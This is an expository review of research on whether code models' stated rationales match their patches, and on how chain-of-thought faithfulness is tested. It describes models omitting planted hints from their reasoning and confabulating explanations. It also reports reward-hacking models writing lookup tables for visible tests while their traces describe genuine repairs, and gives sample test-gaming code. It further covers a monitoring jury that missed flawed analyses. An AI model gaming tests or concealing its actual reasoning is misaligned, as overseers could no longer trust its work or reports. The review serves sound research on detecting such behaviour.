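In 9.5% of all cases, a good rationale was followed by passing code, though Wong and colleagues describe this figure as the rate at which good rationales led to passing code. The pass rate was actually 10.4% after a good rationale (9.5 out of 91.1) and 5.6% after a bad one (0.5 out of 8.9). Programs were nearly twice as likely to pass after a good rationale, but about nine out of ten of those programs still failed.

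Better diagnoses alone could have raised the overall success rate only slightly. If GPT-4 had judged every rationale good, and the success rate after good ones had stayed at 10.4%, the overall rate would have risen only from 10.0% to 10.4%. The fine-tuned students wrote good rationales slightly less often (86.6%) but succeeded after 17.8% of them. In the common languages, the success rates after good rationales were closer, at 15.7% with supplied rationales and 18.1% after fine-tuning.

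The study calls these results a "weak correlation" between rationale and code, which is a less useful description. For the supplied rationales above, the correlation works out to about 0.05. But with so many good rationales and so few working programs, it could not have exceeded 0.10 even if every program that followed a bad rationale had failed.

### Were the rationales really good?

GPT-4 may have rated too many rationales as good. In the study, a good rationale had to be both accurate and detailed enough, but GPT-4 was asked only whether the rationale "provides enough detail to fix the code", so a detailed but wrong one could pass.

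Two of the study's examples suggest that this matters. Wong and colleagues call both rationales "stellar" and attribute the failed repairs to the student. In the first, a Go function should find the largest prime factor of a number. The teacher's rationale was to check every number from 2 up to the square root. For 15, that search finds 3 and stops before it reaches 5, the right answer. The student's code failed to compile because it used `n ** 0.5`, which is not valid in Go, but code that followed the rationale perfectly would also have been wrong.

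In the second example, a Swift function tries to change its input `n`, which Swift does not allow. The teacher advised declaring the parameter with `var` to make it changeable, but Swift removed that option in version 3, released in 2016. The student left the code unchanged. The fine-tuned student gave the correct rationale, though it was supposedly the weaker one, and fixed the function by making a changeable copy of `n` inside it.

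The 91.1% figure is therefore probably too high, and some of the failures that Wong and colleagues attribute to the second link belong to the first. In the Perl example, however, the code was clearly bad even though the advice was good.

The two arms are also hard to compare because they differ in who wrote the rationale, whether the student had any training, and whether its prompt included a solved example. Fine-tuning could have taught the student Perl syntax, better diagnosis, or just the expected form of a repair. The study did not include a student trained on the corrected code without rationales, which would have helped separate these effects. The results fit the view that the student lacked the necessary knowledge of Perl, but they do not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of reasoning.

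### Reviewing a draft instead of planning it

A stronger model can give its advice before or after the code is written. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) paired a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with a more general reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. In one set-up, the reasoning model planned the solution and the coder implemented it. In the other, the coder wrote a draft, the reasoning model reviewed it for bugs, and the coder fixed those the review found. Neither model saw any test results. Miller scored the programs on HumanEval+, which adds many tests to HumanEval.

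| Set-up | Pass@1 on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 78.0% |
| Reasoning model alone | 84.1% |
| Plan, then code | 75.6% |
| Code, then review and fix | 87.8% |
| Code, review and fix, with retries | 90.2% |

In the last set-up, the coder could also retry up to three times if its program failed the examples in the task description.

The coder solved four fewer of the 164 problems with planning, which could be chance, and 16 more with reviewing. Miller suggests that a review is easier to act on because it points to a specific mistake in existing code, whereas a plan has to anticipate mistakes. With reviewing, the coder also gets to solve the problem in its own way first.

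The failures after planning resemble those in Wong and colleagues' study. Miller examined 15 programs that the coder got right alone but wrong with a plan. In seven, the plan suggested a library function and the coder used it without importing the library. In five, the plan's approach was right but the coder implemented it with a bug. Two plans added unnecessary complications, and one "corrected" a deliberate misspelling in a variable name.

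Some of the advantage of reviewing may have other causes. The coder received a list of allowed imports in the review set-up, which could have prevented the most common error. Miller also turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode for reviews but turned it off when testing the model alone, so the gain over that model's own score is hard to interpret. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, and Wang and colleagues' much larger comparison found that plans often helped when they came from a far stronger model.

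On MBPP+, where most tasks have a one-line description and a single example, reviewing added only 2.3 points to the coder's score of 67.5%. It is hard to tell whether a program is wrong without an exact description of what it should do. Miller had the reasoning model write extra examples and edge cases first, but the score did not change because the model could not reliably guess the missing information.

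### From short functions to real bugs

In real projects, models often diagnose bugs much less reliably than in Wong and colleagues' study. In *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to analyse and repair bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. They judged 249 analyses by hand, counting an analysis as correct only if it identified the faulty lines, explained what was wrong with them and described how they caused the failure.

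| Analysis | Number | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66 | 35 (53%) |
| Partly correct | 53 | 3 (6%) |
| Incorrect | 130 | 1 (1%) |

The figure of 35 comes from adding up the study's table, but the study's text gives 25 out of 66, or 37.8%. By either count, GPT-3.5 almost never fixed a bug it had not diagnosed correctly, and a correct diagnosis did not guarantee a fix.

In Wong and colleagues' study, GPT-4 judged about nine in ten rationales good, while Chen, Wu and colleagues judged only about a quarter of the analyses fully correct. Real bugs are harder to diagnose than errors in short functions, and the human judges used a much stricter definition of a correct diagnosis. A stricter definition counts more failures as wrong diagnoses and fewer as correct diagnoses followed by failed patches, so the size of the gap between diagnosis and patch depends partly on the definition.

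When a bug comes from an old benchmark, a model may remember the published fix. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, translated 12 Defects4J bugs from Java to Python. Without any explanation, three newer models fixed 72–78% of the Java originals but only 31–50% of the translations. The researchers checked the Java fixes by hand and the Python fixes with tests, so memory may not explain the whole difference. On the translated bugs, repairs succeeded more often when the explanations had higher quality scores. With explanations from the lowest-scoring quarter, a model could do worse than with none.

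A model may diagnose a bug correctly and still lack information it needs to write the patch. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examined failed repairs of regression errors, which are faults that a change introduces into working software. A wrong diagnosis accounted for 44% of the failures. In another 20%, the fix required something that was not in the prompt, such as a constant defined elsewhere in the project. More reasoning could not have supplied the missing information, but an agent that can search the codebase might find it.

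### Whether the gap persists in stronger models

Stronger models also fail after finding the right place to change, but in different ways. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three attempts each at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues that engineers have checked for clarity. The models failed 243 of the 900 attempts. The researchers compared each failed patch with the developers' fix and looked for the earliest decisive mistake in the agent's record.

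| Where the attempt first went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Strategy and logic of the repair | 90 (37.0%) |
| Understanding the problem | 71 (29.2%) |
| Validation and test constraints | 61 (25.1%) |
| Finding all the places to change | 17 (7.0%) |
| Carrying out the edit | 4 (1.6%) |

The 90 failures of strategy are the closest match to the gap between diagnosis and patch. They make up 10% of all attempts, so the gap persists but is far smaller than the one Wong and colleagues found in seven-billion-parameter models on much easier tasks. Most often, the patch solved only part of the problem, and syntax had little to do with the gap. In Astropy, an astronomy library, one issue asked for a way to add header rows when saving a table in a certain text format. Claude changed the code that writes such tables but not the code that reads them. The program could then save a table but crashed when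 loading it.

These categories depend on judgement, and a partial fix may also reflect a partial diagnosis. Forty of the failures may not be failures, since the researchers found the patches plausible but the tests required a particular format or an undocumented behaviour. In 27 others, the model followed a misleading suggestion in the issue or a leftover comment in the code. Users who report a bug often include their own diagnosis, and a strong model may accept that diagnosis when it is wrong.

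Two other studies found that repair agents sometimes fail to find the faulty code and sometimes find it but fail to fix it. *EviACT* (2026) reports on 200 failed runs of a repair agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None ended in a patch that failed to compile. Some runs never reached the faulty code, and others retrieved the right code but made the wrong change. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined 24 security flaws that the tool PatchAgent had failed to fix in ten out of ten runs. In nine cases, PatchAgent never examined the right place. In nine more, it looked at the right line but edited something else, apparently because it had collected so much irrelevant code. In the other six, it kept working on the right line but never produced a patch that both compiled and stopped the crash. Because the study covered only flaws that PatchAgent failed to fix every time,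 it provides little evidence of how common each problem is in general.

A stronger test is to give agents a better diagnosis and see how many more bugs they fix. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, producing the diagnosis without a language model. Their software runs passing and failing tests and records details such as which conditions hold and which functions the program calls. It then lists up to ten differences between the passing and failing runs, in the order they occur. The list does not prove that one difference causes the next, and it does not give the fix.

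The team tested five agents on 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite. With the list, the average share of issues resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% for the open model Qwen3.5 27B. They also changed the list's contents for two agents, mini-SWE-agent and RepairAgent, both running Qwen3.5. The baseline and full-list figures below are averages of three runs.

| Information added to the issue | Resolved by mini-SWE-agent | Resolved by RepairAgent |
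|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| List from another issue in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| Locations only | 125 | 66 |
| Differences in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 | Not tested |
| Full list | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| Full list, failing tests and their output | 234 | Not tested |

A list from another issue was about as long and looked just as convincing, but it barely helped, so the agents were relying on the diagnosis's information about the specific bug. Knowing where the failing run differed was also much less useful than knowing how and in what order it differed.

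The lists came from the same tests used to judge the repairs, and most developers don't have such tests when a bug report arrives. However, RepairAgent could run those tests even without the list, and it still gained more from the list than any other agent did. Even with the full list and the test output, mini-SWE-agent left 66 of the 300 issues unresolved. Some of those were failures of diagnosis, because the agent still had to work out the fault from the differences, and only 12% of the lists named a line that the developers' fix had changed.

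## What it means for a rationale to be faithful, and how that is tested

A rationale is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the output. A model may write a correct diagnosis before a working patch and still have reached the patch in some other way. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they test it indirectly. Most of these tests need outputs that are easy to compare between runs, so the experiments below used short outputs, such as a multiple-choice letter, a sum or a list of five names, rather than programs.

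### Four properties of a rationale

A rationale is *correct* if its statements are true. It is *plausible* if a reader would find it a sensible way to reach the output. It is *causally used* if changing it could have changed the output. It is *complete* if it mentions everything that substantially affected the output.

Suppose a model can see two tests for the list function, which should return the second-largest distinct value. The tests expect 4 for `[4, 1, 9]` and 3 for `[5, 5, 3]`. The model explains that it has to remove duplicates before sorting, then writes this:

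```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return {(4, 1, 9): 4, (5, 5, 3): 3}.get(tuple(xs))
```

The function looks up the two tested lists and returns `None` for any other. The explanation is correct and plausible, but the code doesn't use it, and it leaves out the expected values that determined the code. Each of the following invented rationales has only one of the four properties:

| Only property | Rationale | What follows |
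|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Remove duplicates and sort. Then `values[-2:-1]` is safe even if one value remains." | The lookup code above. The claim is true in Python but looks like a mistake, because `values[-2]` would crash. |
| Plausible | "Python's `sorted` puts equal numbers in an unpredictable order, so the duplicates have to go first." | The lookup code. The claim sounds reasonable but is false. |
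| Causally used | "Return the first item, whatever the list contains." | `return xs[0]`. The idea is plainly wrong, and the rationale omits that the model chose it to match the test on `[4, 1, 9]`. |
| Complete | "The tests expect 4 and 3, so returning those values for those lists solves the task for every list." | The lookup code, which the model would have written anyway. The rationale names what mattered but draws an absurd conclusion. |

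Faithfulness is mostly a matter of causal use and completeness, but it is not identical to either. A model can faithfully report a mistaken idea, or settle on an answer first and then accurately describe how it got there. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that such *post-hoc* reasoning, written after the model has reached its conclusion, has more ways to be unfaithful but need not be.

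*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causing an answer from justifying it. Someone who knows from memory that 4 + 7 is 11 can still write out steps that justify the answer, even though those steps did not produce it.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts, such as the answer an expert supposedly favoured, and found that the cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the models' rationales.

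Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young treated the hint as the cause and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace acknowledged relying on it. A passing mention was not supposed to count. Five of the hints were in words:

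| Supposed source of the hint | Answers that switched | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) had earlier put R1's rate at 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention. The two studies may also have used different versions of R1 and different standards for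 acknowledgement.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of traces contained words that referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but many may have kept their replies short because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

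The hint test checks completeness for only one factor, the professor's hint, which the researchers chose. It doesn't show whether a trace omits or misdescribes anything else that mattered.

### Cutting, altering and injecting reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a rationale affects the answer by changing the rationale. In *early answering*, they cut the rationale off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer is already the same as the final one, the remaining sentences probably weren't needed to reach it. In other tests, they inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. The answers depended on the rationale much more in some tasks than in others. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the same idea to single steps. It calls a step "decorative" if small changes to the numbers in it and in the surrounding text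 have almost no effect on the answer.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added reasoning to the traces of three reasoning models. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Albert Einstein. The researchers started the model's trace with a sentence that ruled out this item, then let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself. Some sentences gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, such as "I HATE HUMAN. NO Einstein."

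They then asked the model why it had left the item out. They counted an answer as disclosure if it presented the injected reason as the model's own.

| Model | Lists with the item, no injection | Mild reason | Extreme reason | Disclosed mild reason | Disclosed extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
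| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The drop in the first three columns of figures is strong evidence that text in a trace can determine an answer. But the injected sentences were close to commands, and ordinary reasoning steps may have less influence. The traces in these cases also contained the real reason, but the explanations the models gave later, such as having wanted a range of scientific fields, were unfaithful.

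Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every list with an injection, so they must have asked some models why they had omitted an item that was on the list. R1 still included the item in 43.6% of lists after a mild reason. If none of those cases counted as disclosure, R1's disclosure rate among the lists that omitted the item was about 63%, not 35%. For extreme reasons, the same correction raises the rate only from 5% to 7%.

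### Removing a step from the weights

A model can still use a fact after it is deleted from the rationale, because the fact remains in the model's weights. For example, cutting the sentence "a set keeps one copy of each value" leaves that information about Python available to the model. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes *contextual* faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the written text, from *parametric* faithfulness, whether the text matches the knowledge in the weights that produced the answer.

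To test the latter, they had a model write a rationale for a multiple-choice question and divided it into sentences. For each sentence, they started from the original model and trained it briefly to make the sentence's content less probable. They then asked the question again without allowing a rationale. If removing any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the rationale as faithful. The size of a sentence's effect is the fall in the probability of the original answer *y*:

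$$p(y \mid \text{original model}) - p(y \mid \text{model after unlearning})$$

To check for side effects, they gave the altered models other questions from the same dataset, and on average about 95% or more of the answers stayed the same.

Unlearning a sentence changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of rationales across four small models and four datasets. Tutek and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the written rationales, as Lanham and colleagues had done. Unlearning identified more rationales as faithful than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Participants' ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning it.

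If the answer changes, the model probably relied on the removed knowledge. If it doesn't, the rationale may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. More fundamentally, the test only works on questions for which the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale, so it excludes the cases in which writing the rationale changed the result. The test would also be difficult to apply to code, because a model that had unlearned what a set does would probably write worse programs in general.

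### Reading when the answer was settled

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, which sometimes predict the answer it will give while it is still writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They compared the probes with another language model that read only the text so far and reported whether that text had reached an answer.

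On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B almost from the start, long before it was evident from the text. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning between those two points "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, R1's probes started near chance and improved at nearly the same rate as the text reader, so the reasoning seems to have been necessary there. Moments where a model backtracked or announced a realisation also occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probes showed a large change in the predicted answer, so those remarks were not merely performative.

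Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the timing step by step in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a network's internal activations into next-token probabilities. At each step they recorded whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had already appeared in the trace. The two measures agree at a step if both are true or neither is. For example, if the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step trace and the text gives the answer at step 7, the measures disagree at steps 3 to 6, so agreement is 60%.

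The average across models and benchmarks was 61.9%. In 58.0% of the mismatches that the researchers' software flagged, the reasoning in the trace continued after the internal answer had settled, while the probability of that answer hardly changed. Cutting a trace at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, which suggests that the text after that point contributed little.

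The measure concerns only when the answer appeared, so it does not show that 38.1% of the steps were false. A model that settles on an answer early may still describe its reasons accurately. High agreement can also mislead, because a model that never reaches the correct answer, either internally or in writing, scores 100%. Results ranged from 91.6% for one model on a benchmark of knowledge questions to 4.4% for another on a planning benchmark, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. It is also unclear how to apply the method to programs, which consist of hundreds of tokens and have no single answer whose probability researchers could track.

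### Is a rationale unfaithful if it omits a hint?

Hint tests are behind many of the claims that models' reasoning is unfaithful. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model gave one answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it.
2. The hint therefore influenced the answer.
3. A faithful rationale mentions everything that influenced the answer.
4. This rationale does not mention the hint.
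5. It is therefore unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reject the third premise. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, and a few sentences can only summarise it. An incomplete summary may still be true in what it says. For example, the professor's opinion and several facts about the question might all have influenced the model's answer, even though its rationale mentions only the facts.

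They support this with three sets of experiments. In the first, they applied other tests to rationales that had failed the hint test. With Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning a sentence changed the answer for at least half of the rationales they could test, on every dataset and with every type of hint. Replacing the whole rationale with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases. These rationales had omitted the hint, but the answers often depended on their content.

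Second, they generated 128 rationales per question and used the pass@*k* formula from code generation to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* rationales would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the estimate was almost 90% with 16 rationales. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many rationales omit the hint for lack of space. But if each rationale had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, and a user who read only one would still see no mention of it 90% of the time. Generating more rationales made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers, except with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

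Third, they separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the rationale. Let *x* be the question and *c* the rationale written for it, *x<sub>h</sub>* the question with the hint and *c<sub>h</sub>* the rationale written for that, and *p<sub>h</sub>* the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

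The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, but with the rationale it generated with the hint. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on every dataset, even though the rationales never mentioned the professor. The hint therefore worked partly through the rationale, but this doesn't show that the rationale was honest. An argument made up after the model had settled on the professor's answer would have the same effect.

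Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that a missing hint does not make the rest of a rationale false or irrelevant. But a reader checking whether something improper influenced the answer needs the rationale to mention that influence, even if everything else in it is true.

The fourth premise is also less certain than it looks, because researchers have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, a keyword search followed by a panel of three language models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. Nearly all the traces referred to the professor, but Claude often judged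 that the answer did not rest on the professor's opinion. Rankings changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgements. Zaman and Srivastava's judge had a precision of only 36%, though their conclusions held when they kept only rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

An unfaithful rationale is not always merely incomplete. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, without planting hints, whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards "yes" or "no", which the models then rationalised. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for some commercial models but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1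 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) has a plainer example of a false report. A user asked a small model trained on R1's outputs for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers injected the concept of antibiotics into the model. Its trace contained the false claim that the user had first asked about a quark "but then corrected themselves and said antibiotics".

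### When the test changes the mechanism

Tests that alter a rationale assume that the alteration doesn't change how the model works. Kang and colleagues found evidence against this assumption when GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, added three-digit numbers. In a typical step, "511 + 30 = 541", they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641, as it should if it was using the number in the text. Across five kinds of step, the model followed such changes only 39.3% of the time on average. The edits may have changed how the model worked, so this low rate alone doesn't show that it mostly ignored its written steps.

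However, when they let the model continue after a change, it pointed out the error and corrected it in 44 of the 60 traces they read. In two, it carried the error through to a wrong sum. In the other 14, it reached the right sum without mentioning the error, in some cases by inventing an extra step.

They then examined the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For one type of step, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when it could adjust its attention freely. The rate rose to 73.3% when the researchers forced it to use attention patterns from undisturbed sums, but was 14.7% with patterns from other disturbed sums. The model apparently relies on the written number normally and stops when that number looks wrong. The 73.3% comes from an intervention too, so it isn't a clean measure of normal behaviour either, and the experiment covers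 one simple task that the model may be able to do without writing out the steps.

Testing faithfulness by removing the whole rationale can be just as misleading. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one known to be more faithful than the other, by measuring how far their answers shifted without the rationale. The more faithful model's answers should have shifted more, but they shifted less.

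The same problem would affect a test on code. If researchers put a bug into a trace and the final program does not contain it, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the bug.

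## How faithful rationales are in coding tasks

Most of the tests in the previous section had a word or a number as the answer. When the answer is a program, researchers can also check a rationale by comparing the algorithm it describes with the one in the code, and by running the code on inputs that the model has not seen.

### What the code reveals

The lookup version of the list function from the previous section passes both visible tests but fails a hidden test on `[7, 2, 2]`, where the right answer is 2. Its rationale also describes sorting the list and removing duplicates, but its code does neither.

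A failed hidden test does not prove that the model took a shortcut, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, because the program may just have a bug. A shortcut can also pass hidden tests. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-8B contest problems with 12 hidden tests each. In 150 runs, the model took a shortcut and its program still passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs added special cases for the visible inputs to a routine that also worked in general:

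```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [5, 5, 3]:
        return 3
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) >= 2 else None
```

No test on a list of numbers can expose this special case, because the general routine would also return 3, so someone has to read the code to find it.

Comparing a rationale with a program also requires a judge. *ReCode* (2025) uses a language model to assess separately whether the reasoning is sound and whether the code implements it. Separate assessments distinguish code that is consistent with a flawed plan from code that fails to implement a sound one. Xue and colleagues list the second fault as "Claim-Implementation Mismatch".

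### Why a match proves little

A mismatch between the rationale and the code shows that the rationale describes the code wrongly, but the two can match even if the rationale did not produce the code. For example, a model that has memorized the usual solution to the list function may produce both from memory.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes stronger evidence that a trace is faithful. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and an equally long trace without that content should not have the same effect. The model's answer should also not be fixed before the trace reaches it.

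In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these checks on CRUXEval, the benchmark of short Python functions. The model wrote a step-by-step trace of each variable's value and then predicted the output. The researchers changed one value in the trace and asked for the output again. Suppose a function sets `x` to 3, doubles it and returns `x + 1`. The trace gives 3, then 6, then an output of 7. If the researchers change the 6 to 8, a model that relies on the trace should answer 9, while a model that works from the function should still answer 7.

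| Model | Answer matched the model's own trace | Answer matched both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 16% |

Qwen3-235B agreed with its own traces most often and followed edits to them least often. Somov and colleagues conclude that strong code models bypass the trace and compute the output directly from the function. When the models had to pass the trace to a tool that computed the output, most of the gap disappeared. This shows that the models could read the edited trace, but a model can copy a trace into a tool call without relying on it.

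The models may also have noticed that the edited value contradicted the function, as GPT-OSS-20B did with altered sums. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because telling Qwen3-8B that the trace might have been altered and should take priority left its score at 30%. Models were also less likely to follow edits that corrected a wrong trace than edits that introduced an error into a correct one, although the wrong traces probably came from harder functions.

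A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that coders follow even bad plans. A function's source code contains everything needed to work out its output, so the trace is optional, but a contest problem doesn't specify an algorithm, so a plan can supply one. Somov and colleagues also turned off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning, so their results may not hold for long reasoning traces.

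### Lookup tables behind ordinary explanations

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained a model in a setting where it would learn a shortcut, then checked whether its traces mentioned the shortcut. The model, Google's Gemma3-4B, was trained with GRPO to repair faulty contest programs. It saw each program with a set of visible tests and was rewarded only for passing them, so a lookup table of the visible inputs earned as much reward as a real repair. In the paper's example, the prompt told the model not to write such a table.

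The model learned to do so anyway. Its pass rate on visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Some of the failures on hidden tests may have been genuine attempts at repair, but lookup tables became more common as the visible pass rate rose.

The researchers measured disclosure as the share of lookup-table solutions whose trace also contained lookup code. They plot this rate over training without giving exact figures, and report that the model "almost never" disclosed the shortcut after standard training. They found the same pattern when they used a language model to judge the meaning of the traces.

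In one example, the program had to find a small pattern in a larger grid. The trace listed generic edge cases, such as an empty list, and included a plan to slide a window across the grid and compare each part with the pattern. But the final code contained the visible inputs and their expected answers.

The researchers then tried four changes to training. All four kept the same reward and altered only how the model's weights were updated:

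- *Update mask* prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the update is calculated, so the answer has to draw on the trace.
- *Gradient mask* leaves that calculation unchanged but stops training from strengthening the direct connections between prompt and answer.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- *FACT* distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt during training, which makes the prompt less reliable as a direct source for the answer.

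Update mask, CoT Gradient and FACT made disclosure of shortcuts much more common, but gradient mask did not. CoT Gradient had the most stable effect, and its traces disclosed nearly every shortcut, according to the language-model judge. But the models kept writing lookup tables, and their hidden-test scores stayed at about 32%. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern.

"Disclosure" here means only that a reader can see from the trace what the model is about to do, even if the trace describes it as something else. In the grid example, the traces from the three successful methods contained the lookup table but introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. The changes may have worked mainly by moving the first draft of the table into the trace. That still helps someone checking the trace, and it avoids rewarding particular wording, a practice that can make a trace less truthful.

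### A jury that could not tell good analyses from bad

A lookup table is easy to recognise in a trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, where models had to decide whether code had a security flaw, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1) then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors were given the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Li and colleagues measured the jury's accuracy against human labels and compared it with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, "correct". The jury's accuracy for the second and third models below comes from the study's counts.

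| Model that wrote the analysis | Cases | Jury's accuracy | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59 | 42% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 56% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58 | 55% | 62% |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and called most of the others partially correct. In one case, the 14B model claimed that null characters inside a string would make C's `strlen` function underestimate the space needed to copy it, causing an overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but `strlen` and the copying functions all stop at the same null character, so the copies would fit.

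The jury did better when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others, scoring 66% against a baseline of 53% for the 14B model, but the difference was not statistically significant. A jury with models from three companies scored 71% on this task, which was significant in an exploratory test. The researchers deliberately included a large share of cases that the monitor tended to get wrong, so these scores probably understate how well such a jury would do on ordinary cases.

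Li and colleagues stress that the jury's failure does not show that the traces were unfaithful. The jury judged whether an analysis was right, and a model can faithfully report a mistaken idea about `strlen`. They also found some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the model's verdicts. When they suppressed a direction in the 14B model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). In 23 of the 59 cases, they could not compare verdicts because their software could not read at least one of the outputs.

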